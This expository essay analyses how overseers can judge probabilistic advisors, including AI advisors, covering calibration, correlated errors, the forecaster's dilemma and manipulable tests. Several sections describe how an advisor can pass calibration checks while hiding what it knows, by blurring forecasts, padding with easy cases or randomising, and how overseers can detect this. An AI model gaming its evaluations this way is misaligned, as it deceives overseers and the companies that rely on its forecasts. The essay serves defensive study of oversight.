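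### Two hundred cases, or far fewer

Suppose the advisor has given 200 independent pieces of advice, each with 90% confidence. About 20 should fail, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2. If 35 fail, that is 15 more than expected, or about 3.5 standard deviations. A calibrated advisor would have that many failures in fewer than one in a thousand such records. The advisor can still blame bad luck for any single failure, but not for the total.

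The overseer should choose carefully which rival success rates to test. Those 35 failures favour a true success rate of 80% over the advisor's 90% by about 125 to 1. But they favour 90% over 70% by about 20 to 1, because a rate of 70% would have produced around 60 failures. An overseer who tested only 70% would therefore clear the advisor. Averaging the likelihood ratios for several rival rates avoids this mistake and keeps the 1-in-20 limit on false accusations.

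All of this assumes that the cases are independent, and they often aren't. One recession can sink a dozen plans. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for the damage. If an advisor makes N forecasts in each of T periods, and the errors of any two forecasts in the same period have correlation ρ, the variance of the measured accuracy is

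σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T,

where σ² is the variance for a single forecast. Making more forecasts per period shrinks only the first term.

If the 200 pieces of advice came in ten quarterly batches of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 within each batch, the standard deviation of the number of failures rises from 4.2 to 7.2. Thirty-five failures are then only 2.1 standard deviations above the expected number. If all 200 came in one quarter, even a correlation of 0.05 raises the standard deviation to 14, and 35 failures are unremarkable. The 200 cases then provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. An AI advisor that many companies consult is especially prone to correlated failures, because one mistaken assumption can recur in every answer it gives.

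Elections show how bad the shortage can get. Polling errors tend to run in the same direction everywhere, so forecasts for 50 states provide less evidence than 50 independent forecasts would. Grimmer and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly needs 24 of them, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. They also imagine a race, repeated every four years, in which the favourite has an 89% chance of winning. A forecaster who always says 89% needs 2,588 years to reliably outperform one who always says 85%. Both calculations are best cases because they assume that elections never change in character.

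When outcomes are correlated, an advisor can also stake its whole record on one guess. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a model forecasting US politics in 2025 as of 2023, when the presidential election looks like a coin toss. The model can pick a winner and make every other forecast as if that candidate had won. Half the time, this one lucky guess will give it an excellent record across dozens of questions.

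It takes many questions to separate skill from luck, even when the questions are independent. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is always ten percentage points off. On questions that are really 50–50, the error worsens the Brier score by 0.01 on average, while luck moves the score on each question by about 0.1. The worse forecaster therefore wins 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. MacKay won the York tournament by 0.002, well below the 0.02 margin above which, by MacKay's rule of thumb, the winner is almost certainly the best forecaster.

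### Why rare disasters are hardest to score

If an advisor puts the yearly chance of a serious accident at 1% when it is really 3%, and an accident costs $100 million, the company will budget for an expected loss of $1 million a year when it should budget for $3 million. With one forecast a year, the overseer would need about 230 years to catch the mistake, or about 2,300 years if both probabilities were ten times smaller.

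Almost every year passes without an accident, and such a year provides very little evidence about which advisor's estimate is right. The little it provides favours the lower estimate, even when that estimate is wrong. If the true annual risk is 3%, there is a 54% chance of no accident in 20 years, and that record would favour an estimate of 1% over the correct one by 1.5 to 1. An overseer who relied on the 20-year record would therefore be more likely than not to prefer the worse advisor, and would do so until the first accident.

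Asking only who foresaw the disasters that happened is a poor way to judge forecasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed this by simulating 10,000 outcomes in which a third of the variation was predictable and the rest was chance. One forecaster knew everything that could be known, one always gave the long-run average, and an "extremist" added 2.5 standard deviations to the best forecast.

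| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecasts badly overall but easily beats other forecasters on the extreme cases. Extreme outcomes usually result partly from bad luck that nobody could have foreseen, so honest forecasts of them look too low in hindsight. A forecaster can therefore be honest and take the blame after a disaster, or predict disaster every time and seem to have foreseen the one that happens. Lerch and colleagues call this choice the forecaster's dilemma, and cite the Italian scientists whom a court convicted of manslaughter after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake and whom a higher court later acquitted.

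The effect appears in real data too. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best over all quarters looked poor when only the most extreme tenth of quarters were scored. On those quarters, all four models also seemed better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense as a measure of skill. The dilemma fades when events are highly predictable, because chance then has little to do with which ones turn out extreme.

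Partial versions of the mistake also distort advice. If a review counts failures w times as heavily as successes, an advisor who believes the chance of failure is p does best by reporting wp/(wp + 1 − p). With a true risk of 10% and failures counting ten times as much, the best report is 53%. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds* (2024) describes this as encouraging the forecaster to hedge.

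Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted, never by what happened. In the paper's supermarket example, every item that sold no units on a given day had a forecast above zero, since nobody predicts negative sales, so a review of the unsold items will always find that the forecasts were too high. A fair check is whether all the items with a forecast of five sold five on average.

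### Scores that emphasise extremes

An overseer who cares most about disasters can give extra weight to questions about large losses instead of to cases where large losses occurred. The company might ask for the chance that a plan loses more than $1 million, more than $5 million and more than $10 million, score each answer by the Brier rule, and give the $10 million answer the most weight. That answer is scored whether or not the loss occurs, so an advisor that overstates the risk scores worse on average. The threshold-weighted scores that Lerch and colleagues examine extend this idea to every possible threshold. In their simulation, the extremist again ranks last under such scores.

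Weighting adds no information to the record, though, and Lerch and colleagues found that it rarely made tests much better at identifying the superior forecast. If no loss in the record exceeds the top threshold, the forecaster who gave the lowest probability of exceeding it scores best on that threshold. In their simulations where extreme outcomes were common, raising the threshold made the tests increasingly favor the forecast that underestimated how likely such outcomes were.

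*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong behaviour at the far extreme. A forecaster can be badly wrong about the worst outcomes with almost no effect on their expected score. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) reports that training a model on weighted scores doesn't guarantee reliable forecasts of extremes either, and suggests measuring errors in the tail directly and adding them to the training penalty.

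### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, thinks yes-or-no forecasts are the wrong tool for catastrophes. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo called the use of forecasting tournaments to assess such risks a "masquerade". They were criticising the research programme that Tetlock built around superforecasters, amateurs whose forecasts are unusually accurate.

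The argument concerns fat-tailed quantities, such as deaths in wars and pandemics, where a few enormous cases dominate the total. A tournament might ask whether losses will exceed some threshold K. The company needs to know how much it stands to lose, which also depends on how far beyond K the losses could go. For a common family of fat-tailed distributions, Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, shows that the expected loss from events beyond K is

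K × (probability of exceeding K) × α/(α − 1),

where a smaller α means a fatter tail. Take a 1% chance of losing more than $1 million. With α = 3, the expected loss from such events is $15,000. With α = 1.1, it is $110,000. An advisor who correctly says "1%" gets the same score in both worlds, but the company needs seven times as much insurance in one as in the other.

When α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite and the formula no longer works. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo put pandemics in that class. They note that even when α is about 1.13, it takes 10¹⁴ observations to estimate an average as reliably as 30 observations do for a bell curve. They want policymakers to study the shape of the tail and take precautions early, because evidence of a rare catastrophe comes only when it happens.

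Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that they had never set out to measure such tails in their tournaments. The sponsors had chosen questions about outcomes that experts thought were between 10% and 90% likely, so that forecasters could get feedback quickly. Tetlock and his colleagues conceded that the benefits of their methods should shrink towards zero as events get rarer, but said nobody had tested where that happens. They accepted that tiny probabilities would require other measures, such as logarithmic scores.

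Their main counterargument is that precaution depends on probabilities too. Society can't guard against every imaginable disaster, and choosing among them means judging some more likely than others. Better forecasters can catch as many real threats with fewer false alarms. To catch half of the real threats, superforecasters would raise false alarms on 16% of the harmless cases and ordinary forecasters on 31%, according to rough illustrative curves based on tournament data. Policymakers would then have to decide how many false alarms to accept. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the two programmes complement each other.

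In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) rejected the offer, arguing that skill at estimating the chance of crossing a threshold gives no information about how much harm would follow. They asked what practical difference it would make to refine the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%.

Later evidence partly supports each side. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term catastrophe, so a good short-term record couldn't show whose warnings to believe. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned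 unlikely events that didn't happen. But when an unlikely event did happen, it gave some evidence about whose forecasts were better. Experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. AI systems achieved it in July 2025, which favoured the experts by nearly 4 to 1, the ratio of the two probabilities.

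Taleb is right that a record on yes-or-no questions can't show whether an advisor is a good judge of how bad things could get, but someone still has to decide which dangers are likely enough to guard against, as Tetlock argues. A strong record on everyday questions is therefore only weak support for an advisor's view of catastrophes, whether that view is alarming or soothing, and an overseer has to examine how the advisor reached its estimate.

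### What a case review can find

A case review can find faults that the score of a single forecast doesn't reflect. In the warehouse case, the files might include a survey showing that the new building's floor can't carry the company's shelving. An advisor that never mentioned the survey ignored evidence, whether or not the move succeeded.

The reasoning may also contradict the number. If an advisor writes that the move depends on three independent conditions, each with an 80% chance, the chance of all three is 0.8³, or about 51%, so a stated figure of 90% needs an explanation. Or the number may lack good evidence. An advisor who says 95% based on the seller's brochure, when only seven in ten similar moves have worked, could be lucky many times before a score revealed the problem.

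Findings like these can be much stronger evidence than an outcome, so a single case can be strong evidence against an advisor even when the failure alone is not. Suppose careful advisors overlook a crucial document in 2% of cases and idle ones in 40%. An idle advisor is then 20 times as likely as a careful one to make that omission, so finding it in one file gives the overseer as much evidence as about 20 outcomes did in the first example. These rates are invented, and an overseer would have to review many files to learn the real ones.

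There is some evidence that written reasoning reveals skill. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) found that software could identify skilled forecasters and accurate predictions from the language of written justifications alone. Skilled forecasters came across as more open-minded and uncertain. The paper advises against using such models for decisions about people's careers. Advisors could also learn to imitate the style.

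The overseer can also test an AI advisor's reasoning directly by asking the same question several times with the floor survey in the file and several times without it. If the answers don't differ, the survey had no visible effect on the estimate, whatever the advisor wrote about it.

A review can't replace the record, because reasoning can look sound and still be overconfident. Six of twenty well-argued forecasts made at 90% confidence may turn out wrong, and a reviewer reading them one by one might not notice.

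### Sampling at random and hiding the outcome

Most organisations review the cases that went wrong, which creates another form of the forecaster's dilemma. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pieces of advice, 100 are careless. Careless advice fails 30% of the time and careful advice 10%, so 30 careless pieces and 90 careful ones fail. A reviewer who examines all 120 failures will find carelessness in a quarter of them, although only a tenth of all the advice was careless. The reviewer will also miss the 70 careless pieces that happened to work out.

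Picking cases at random solves both problems. A random sample has the same rate of carelessness as the whole record, apart from chance variation, and even a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one careless case. Random selection also gives the advisor a reason to take care over plans that will probably succeed anyway, because every piece of advice is equally likely to be reviewed.

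An overseer may still want to examine every failure, to learn from it or because the harm was serious. The estimate can still be fair if the overseer also reviews a random sample of successes and gives each one more weight. In the example, the overseer could review all 120 failures and a random tenth of the 880 successes. The failures would contain 30 careless cases and the sampled successes about 7. Counting each of those 7 ten times gives 30 + 70 = 100 careless cases, the correct total, from 208 reviews instead of 1,000. The overseer can also review high-stakes questions more often than trivial ones without bias towards failures, provided the choice depends on what was at stake when the advisor answered.

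Random selection doesn't stop reviewers from judging the work by its result. Someone who knows that the floor collapsed will think the survey's warning was obvious, even if it was one line among hundreds. So the overseer should give reviewers the file as it stood on the day of the advice and keep the outcome from them. Mixing successes with failures also helps, because reviewers then can't assume that every case ended badly.

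The outcome still counts as evidence when it is hidden from the reviewer, because the score already includes it. A failure at 90% stated confidence favours overconfidence by 3 to 1. If that failure also leads the reviewer to call the reasoning careless, and the overseer treats the verdict as separate evidence worth another 3 to 1, the overseer has counted one failure twice and reached 9 to 1. The overseer can properly add the reviewer's verdict to the score if the reviewer didn't know the outcome.

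Hindsight can affect a review even when the reviewer searches only for pages published before the outcome. Paleka and colleagues searched the web for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, and the results still featured the virology institute that became famous during the pandemic. A search for "jan 6" with a cut-off before 2020 returned pages on how the US counts its electoral votes. A reviewer who reconstructs the evidence afterwards will therefore find the important clues easier to spot than they were at the time. A language model acting as reviewer may also have learned the outcome in training, even if its developer states an earlier cut-off date. It is safer to save the evidence when the advisor gives the advice, and to use an AI reviewer released before the outcome.

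The selection of cases can also reveal the answers. If an advisor forecast in 2023 whether a war would break out by 2036, the question can have an answer today only if the war has already begun. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used test set had this flaw. The remedy is to add a forecast to the record, or to the pool for review, only after its deadline has passed and only if either answer was possible.

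Reviewers can also help detect shading if each reads the evidence and writes down a probability before the overseer shows them the advisor's number. If several independent reviewers arrive at about 90% and the advisor said 60%, the overseer has grounds to ask why. The reviewers may all have missed something that the advisor saw, in which case the advisor can point to it in the file.

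## Whether an advisor can pass a test without being informative

A long record will expose an advisor whose 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time. But an advisor may pass the same check while knowing nothing about the plans, or while withholding much of what it knows. In the simplest case, the advisor says 70% every time, and it passes only while the overall success rate stays at 70%. Economists and statisticians have studied what a cleverer bluffer could do, and they have found very few tests that it must fail.

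### How a forecaster who knows nothing can look calibrated

No fixed forecasting rule can stay calibrated against an adversary who knows the rule and controls the events. The adversary can make an event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so that every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points.

In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can come as close to calibration as it likes, with near certainty, on every possible sequence of outcomes if it may choose its numbers partly at random. It needs no knowledge of what produces the outcomes. The result holds even if an adversary who knows the forecaster's method and all its past forecasts chooses the outcomes, as long as the adversary fixes each outcome before seeing the random draw for that forecast.

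Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. So far, events it forecast at 40% have happened 3 more times in total than they should have, and events it forecast at 50% have happened 3 fewer times. It now tosses a coin to decide whether to say 40% or 50%. If the event happens, saying 40% raises the surplus by 0.6, while saying 50% cuts the shortage by 0.5. If the event doesn't happen, saying 40% cuts the surplus by 0.4, while saying 50% raises the shortage by 0.5. Either way, the combined error grows by only 0.05 on average, and by even less with a finer scale of forecasts. If the two errors differ in size, the forecaster weights the coin towards the forecast with the smaller error.

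If one of the forecaster's numbers has no error yet, it uses that one. Otherwise, it can always find such a pair of neighbouring numbers, because forecasts of 0% can only build up a surplus and forecasts of 100% only a shortage, so somewhere in between, a number with a surplus must be followed by one with a shortage.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a more general argument that treats forecasting as a game against the world. If the world had to announce its odds first, the forecaster could work out the chance of each event, round it to the nearest number on its scale, and be calibrated except for rounding error. The minimax theorem, a result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that the forecaster can do just as well without hearing the odds, provided it randomises in the right way.

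An overseer can make the test harder to pass by also checking calibration on parts of the record. Suppose plans fail twice, then succeed twice, and the pattern repeats. An advisor that always says 50% is calibrated overall, and also on the odd-numbered and even-numbered plans separately. The overseer would catch it by checking only the plans that came right after two failures, all of which succeed. But Foster and Vohra describe a later theorem that a randomising forecaster can eventually pass every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out.

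### How far the result extends

Replacing calibration with a better test doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, and a forecaster who states the true probabilities will pass at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni showed that a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass such a test at least 95% of the time, on every sequence of outcomes, by randomizing forecasts in a way suited to the test. Foster and Vohra explain that this is possible because a lottery over possible worlds is itself a possible world. If outcomes were generated by a random method meant to make ignorant forecasters fail, a forecaster who was told the method could pass by stating its odds.

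Keeping the test secret is only a partial safeguard. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, prove that when an overseer picks among such tests by lottery, an ignorant advisor who knows the odds can still be confident of passing. They also note that no single strategy passes every test, so an overseer gets some protection if the advisor can't guess the odds.

Sandroni's theorem applies to tests with a deadline. He and Wojciech Olszewski extended it to overseers who may reject the advisor at any time but never have to clear it. In *Many inspections are manipulable*, Shmaya (2008) then removed the time limit. Even an overseer who could read an endless record of period-by-period forecasts would have no reliable test, except those whose existence depends on the axiom of choice, an assumption in set theory. Shmaya's proof shows that a strategy for passing without being informative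 exists but doesn't construct one, so a real advisor might not be able to find one for tests unlike calibration.

Proper scoring rules don't solve this problem when there is only one advisor. They rank forecasters, as Foster and Vohra point out, but to pass or fail a single forecaster, the overseer would have to know the best score anyone could have achieved. For example, an average Brier loss of 0.21 is excellent if nobody could have told the plans apart, but poor if research could have reduced it to 0.13.

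### Asking for more, or assuming more

These theorems concern overseers who see only the forecasts that the advisor made. Olszewski and Sandroni's test instead requires a complete theory in advance, with a probability for the next event after every possible history, including those that never happen. For each theory, they choose a set of sequences that has zero probability under that theory, and reject the theory if the real sequence is in the set. The true theory therefore passes with certainty. But the sets are spread so densely among the possible sequences that any method of inventing theories at random must fail on a great many sequences.

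Olszewski and Sandroni don't go so far as to recommend the test. They don't claim that an uninformed expert would probably fail it, because those many sequences may still be very unlikely.

Nobody could extract a complete theory from a human advisor, but an overseer can get closer to one with an AI system by saving a copy and running it on invented histories. An advisor that uses the coin-tossing strategy chooses each forecast by looking at its past errors, so its forecast for a plan would change if the overseer altered the results of unrelated earlier plans. An honest advisor's forecast should depend mostly on the plan itself.

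Bluffing can also take too much computing. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a simple test in which the outcomes, read as binary digits, may spell out a large number followed by its factors. The forecaster fails if it gave low odds to a correct factorisation that then appears. Someone who knows how the world produces the sequence passes easily, but a bluffer would have to factor large numbers, which is hard enough that commercial encryption has relied on it. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. A large AI model with a good calibration chart fits that description. Calibration tests also lack the protection of Fortnow and Vohra's test, because the coin-tossing strategy needs almost no computing.

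An overseer who knows something about the world can rule out some bluffs. If every plan had the same unknown chance of success, independently of the others, the overseer could demand a single number at the start and compare it with the eventual success rate, so a bluffer would have to guess. But honest advisors should be allowed to learn as results come in, and an ignorant advisor could then start with a vague guess and learn the rate from the same results. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, studied worlds of this type, where the order of the outcomes carries no information. An ignorant advisor can still pass any test on a finite record that an informed one would be likely to pass, but Sandroni and Shmaya construct a test on an infinite record that an ignorant advisor can't be sure of passing.

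### Comparing several advisors

A second advisor lets the overseer compare the first advisor's forecasts with ones the first doesn't control. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two advisors knows the true probabilities, the overseer can identify which one, as reliably as it likes, within a fixed number of forecasts. Their method amounts to multiplying likelihood ratios, as in the test of an advisor's 90% against the overseer's 70%.

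Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed grouping plans by one advisor's forecast and checking the other advisor's calibration within each group. Suppose one advisor always says 70%, while another says 90% for half the plans and 50% for the rest, and both are calibrated. Among the plans that the second advisor rated 90%, the first advisor's 70% is 20 points too low. The second advisor's forecasts remain calibrated under this check because the first advisor's forecasts never vary, so all the plans fall into one group.

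These methods work only if at least one advisor is well informed. If neither knows the truth, two advisors can independently produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test whatever happens, as Olszewski and Sandroni showed in another paper. A bluffer that knows its rival's method can also pass, because the rival's forecasts then become part of a known test. Two copies of one AI model therefore make poor rivals, since they lack the same knowledge and each can predict what the other will say. Tournaments that score many AI systems on the same questions are larger comparative tests.

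Advisors are harder to compare when they recommend actions instead of stating probabilities, because the company learns only how the chosen action turned out. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision-maker and a rival advisor who each want to appear better informed than the other. If they choose simultaneously, a suitably designed average score identifies the better informed one in the long run. If one of them reacts to the other's choice, no such score works in general. One does exist for accepting or rejecting a risky project if the rival speaks first.

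Even the tests that work can lead to worse decisions, because the decision-maker chooses in order to win the test. When there are two options, no scoring test that identifies the better informed side can guarantee more than half the value of the best decisions, the same share a company could get by tossing a coin.

### Contracts that only an informed advisor would accept

If the overseer offers a contract meant to attract only informed advisors, an ignorant one that can manipulate the test may accept it too. Olszewski and Sandroni consider a contract that pays a fee for a theory and imposes a larger penalty if a test rejects it. Suppose the fee is $100, the penalty is $1,000, and the truth has a 5% risk of rejection. An informed advisor expects to make $50, so it signs. An ignorant advisor that can manipulate the test also faces a risk of only about 5%, whatever happens, so it signs as well.

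In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) show that the difficulty of screening out charlatans comes from treating expertise as fixed knowledge. If experts can't learn anything more, a charlatan would also accept any contract that all of them would accept. The result changes if expertise means knowing how to learn more. In their contract, the advisor receives a payment, names the outcome it considers least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs.

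To add dollar amounts to their example, suppose a plan's chance of success is either 75% or 25%, and a pilot study indicates the right figure three times in four. The company offers $450 with a penalty of $1,000. A charlatan who thinks both figures equally likely has a 50% risk of paying the penalty, expects to lose $50, and declines. An expert with the same belief can run the study and name the outcome it suggests is less likely, which cuts the risk to 37.5%. The expert expects to gain $75 before paying for the study, and accepts if the study costs less than that.

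A charlatan who believes that the plan has a 60% chance of success expects to gain $50 and signs too. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to every expert fails to deter charlatans who hold certain beliefs. The contract deters an advisor that knows it is ignorant, but an ignorant but overconfident one will sign.

*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) uses a rival advisor instead. Each advisor receives the amount by which its Brier score beats the rival's, plus a small bonus. If the true chance could be either 30% or 90%, an ignorant advisor's safest forecast is 60%, which is 30 points from both. Against a rival that knows the true chance, it expects to lose 0.3² = 0.09, so a bonus of 0.05 is too small for it to accept the contract. An informed advisor expects at least the 0.05. The contract works even with a single question, but only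 if the ignorant advisor judges the offer by its worst case and fears that the rival is informed. Two ignorant advisors that give identical forecasts will both collect the bonus.

### When an informed advisor blurs its forecasts

An informed advisor can pass a calibration test by being honest, but it can also pass while saying much less than it knows. Suppose half of a company's plans have a 90% chance of success and half have a 50% chance, and the advisor can tell which are which but says 70% for every plan. Since 70% of the plans succeed, the advisor is perfectly calibrated.

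Honest forecasts would have an expected Brier loss of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on the better plans and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the others, or 0.17 on average. The blurred forecasts have an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the resolution the advisor discarded.

Jain and Perchet (2026) show in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* that, in the long run, an advisor can pass a calibration test with any mean-preserving contraction of its truthful forecasts, and with nothing else. The advisor makes a contraction by mixing cases that have different chances and giving each mixture its true average. For example, it could say 80% for three quarters of the 90% plans and one quarter of the 50% plans, and 60% for all the others. Of the plans it rates 80%, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8 will succeed. It can't say 95%, because no mixture of its plans succeeds that often. Calibration therefore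 stops an advisor from exaggerating what it knows but lets it hide as much as it likes. The company can't correct for this mixing as it could for milder shading, because one number now covers different kinds of plan.

An advisor may gain from blurring if it has a stake in what the company decides. Suppose the company approves every plan rated 60% or higher and pays the advisor a fee for each approval. Honest forecasts get half the plans approved, and saying 70% for every plan gets them all approved. Jain and Perchet prove that an advisor facing a calibration test can do as well for itself as it could by publicly committing to its favourite disclosure rule. In their example, a financial platform knows the true chances are 5% or 95%, but it may do best by announcing 15% and 85%, because vaguer forecasts keep users on the platform longer, looking for more information. The developer of an AI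 advisor can also have this motive. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) analyses a firm that designs a prediction model and skews its forecasts to influence users, while keeping the forecasts acceptably calibrated.

A company that ignores the numbers and learns from experience can do worse still. Jain and Perchet consider a company that responds to each kind of forecast with whichever action has worked best after that kind of forecast so far. The advisor uses two labels honestly for the first half of the time and then swaps them. The company is slow to adjust, and in their numerical example the advisor's average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.5.

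On a finite record, an advisor can score better on the usual measures of calibration by making its forecasts less informative. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that under every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing all of an advisor's forecasts with their average never increases the measured error. In one example, the true chances lie between one third and two thirds. An advisor that honestly reports them almost never states the same number twice, so the most common measure compares each forecast with a single outcome, either 0 or 1, and the error is at least a third. An advisor that always says 50% has an error close to zero on a long record.

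An advisor can also use easy cases to make its record look calibrated. If it says 60% for 100 plans that have even chances, about 50 will succeed, which is 10 too few. If it then says 60% for 25 plans that are certain to succeed, it reaches about 75 successes out of 125, or 60%. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) analyzes a series of coin tosses followed by an equal number of certain outcomes. It shows that under one measure, an honest forecaster's total penalty grows with the square root of the series' length, while a forecaster who misreports strategically can keep its penalty below a fixed limit.

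Hartline and colleagues designed a measure that removes the reward for misreporting. It splits the forecasts at a cut-off, adds up forecasts minus outcomes on each side, squares the two totals, and averages the result over all possible cut-offs. Honest forecasts give the lowest expected error. But any sound measure of calibration must approach zero for a calibrated advisor as the record grows, and the advisor that says 70% for everything is calibrated. Its penalty therefore shrinks towards zero, whereas blurring still adds 0.04 per plan to its Brier score.

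That penalty may still be too small to stop the advisor from blurring. If each point of Brier loss costs the advisor $1,000, blurring costs it $40 a plan. But the extra approvals earn it an average of half a fee per plan, so it will still blur if the fee is more than $80.

### How much of this applies to a real AI advisor

The theorems about ignorant advisors assume harsher conditions than most overseers face. They require a test that an honest advisor would pass in any conceivable world, including one where each outcome is chosen to make the forecast look wrong. They also assume that the advisor randomises deliberately and knows the test, or at least the probability that each test will be used. The coin-tossing strategy also needs a long record, because its errors cancel only on average. The outcomes of a company's warehouse plans aren't chosen to defeat forecasts, and the company usually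 knows something about how often such plans succeed.

In ordinary conditions, a bluffer hardly needs the strategies from the theorems to pass a test. It can state the base rate or, if success rates drift slowly, follow the recent average. The overseer can respond to either kind of bluff by comparing the advisor's Brier score with the scores that the base rate and the recent average would have received on the same questions. As long as the outcomes don't react to the forecasts, randomising won't let an advisor with no information of its own beat the base rate on average.

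Screening contracts carry over less well to AI advisors, because they need an advisor that is free to decline the contract and cares about the payment. They may be better suited to the firm that sells an AI system than to the system itself.

Blurring is the more realistic danger. Jain and Perchet's exact result assumes a long record, a statistical pattern that stays stable over time, a heavy penalty for failing the test, and a company that takes calibrated forecasts at face value. But blurring itself requires only an advisor that knows more than the company and has a reason to hide what it knows. Such an advisor can still beat the base rate. The advisor that says 80% and 60% has an expected loss of 0.20, compared with 0.21 for the base rate, but it has hidden three quarters of the resolution it could have provided.

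An overseer can look for blurring by splitting plans with the same forecast by something it can observe itself. If plans rated 70% succeeded 90% of the time when the building had passed a floor survey, and 50% of the time when it hadn't, the forecasts left out something the advisor could have used. This check can't show whether the advisor hid the survey or never read it, and it won't work if only the advisor could have found the pattern. With an AI system, the overseer can also give the same plans to a fresh copy that gains nothing from the company's decision. If the copy forecasts 90% and 50% where the original forecast 70% for both, that is evidence of blurring. Matching forecasts don't rule out blurring, because the copy may not have noticed that its incentives were different.

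## Experiments on how people judge forecasters after the outcome

A hedge protects an advisor from blame only if the people who judge the advisor accept it. Most of them remember roughly what the advisor said, see what happened, and decide how much to trust it next time, without ever calculating a Brier score. Psychologists have studied these judgments mainly with short invented stories in which someone makes a forecast and the event then happens or doesn't.

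### "Unlikely" or "20%"

Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, told 291 people about an erupting volcano near a city. A volcanologist called it "unlikely" that the lava would flow 3.5 kilometres, gave the chance as "20%", or wrote "unlikely (20%)". The lava then flowed further than that. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning this. The ratings fell for every wording, least for "20%" and most for "unlikely". Adding the number to the word helped little, since experts who did so lost significantly more credibility than those who gave the number alone.

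In the next experiment, 243 people read about a forest fire or a flood. They again rated forecasters who said "unlikely" worst, and rated those who said "20%" or "10–30%" about equally well. Another 246 people did not clearly distinguish between "20%", a narrow range and a wide one.

The lava flow didn't prove either wording wrong, but participants rated "unlikely" as much less correct than "20%". Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so the event seems to contradict it, whereas "20%" doesn't direct attention that way.

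A simpler explanation is that people prefer numbers to words. The unlikely event happened in all three experiments, so they couldn't separate this explanation from the one based on the word's slant. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also covered "likely" events that didn't happen, and numbers gave no advantage there. The researchers had not yet tested an "unlikely" event that doesn't happen. If people simply prefer numbers, they should still judge a forecaster who said "20%" more favorably, but if the word's slant matters, they should prefer one who said "unlikely", because that word suggested the correct outcome.

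Another team tested this with 258 Canadians and Americans, who imagined consulting a financial advisor about a company's stock. The advisor said that a large rise over the next year was "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance". In the story, participants followed the advice, buying the stock after a high forecast and not buying it after a low one. The story ended with them much richer or much poorer than if they had done the opposite. Participants then rated the forecast's accuracy, their future trust in the advisor, and the blame or credit the advisor deserved. The researchers combined these ratings, with blame reversed, into one measure of credibility.

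A forecast counted as accurate if the outcome it favoured happened. Credibility averaged 6.97 after accurate forecasts and 3.92 after inaccurate ones, a gap of about one and a half standard deviations. Advisors who had allowed a 30% chance of failure were still rated much less credible when the stock fell. But no advisor in the story said the stock was certain to rise, so the experiment can't show whether saying 70% reduced the loss of credibility.

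The choice between words and numbers mattered only for low chances. When the stock rose against the forecast, forecasters who had said "20%" were more credible than those who had said "unlikely", by 0.96 standard deviations. When the stock fell, as forecast, those who had said "unlikely" were more credible, by 0.80. For high chances, forecasters were equally credible whether they used words or numbers, whatever happened. This supports the slant explanation, since "likely" and "70%" both point towards the event.

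An advisor that says "20%" rather than "unlikely" therefore loses less credibility when the event happens, but it also gains less when the event doesn't happen, which is four times out of five if the estimate is right. The advisor would do better with the number if people judged it only after surprises, but probably better with "unlikely" if they judged it on every forecast.

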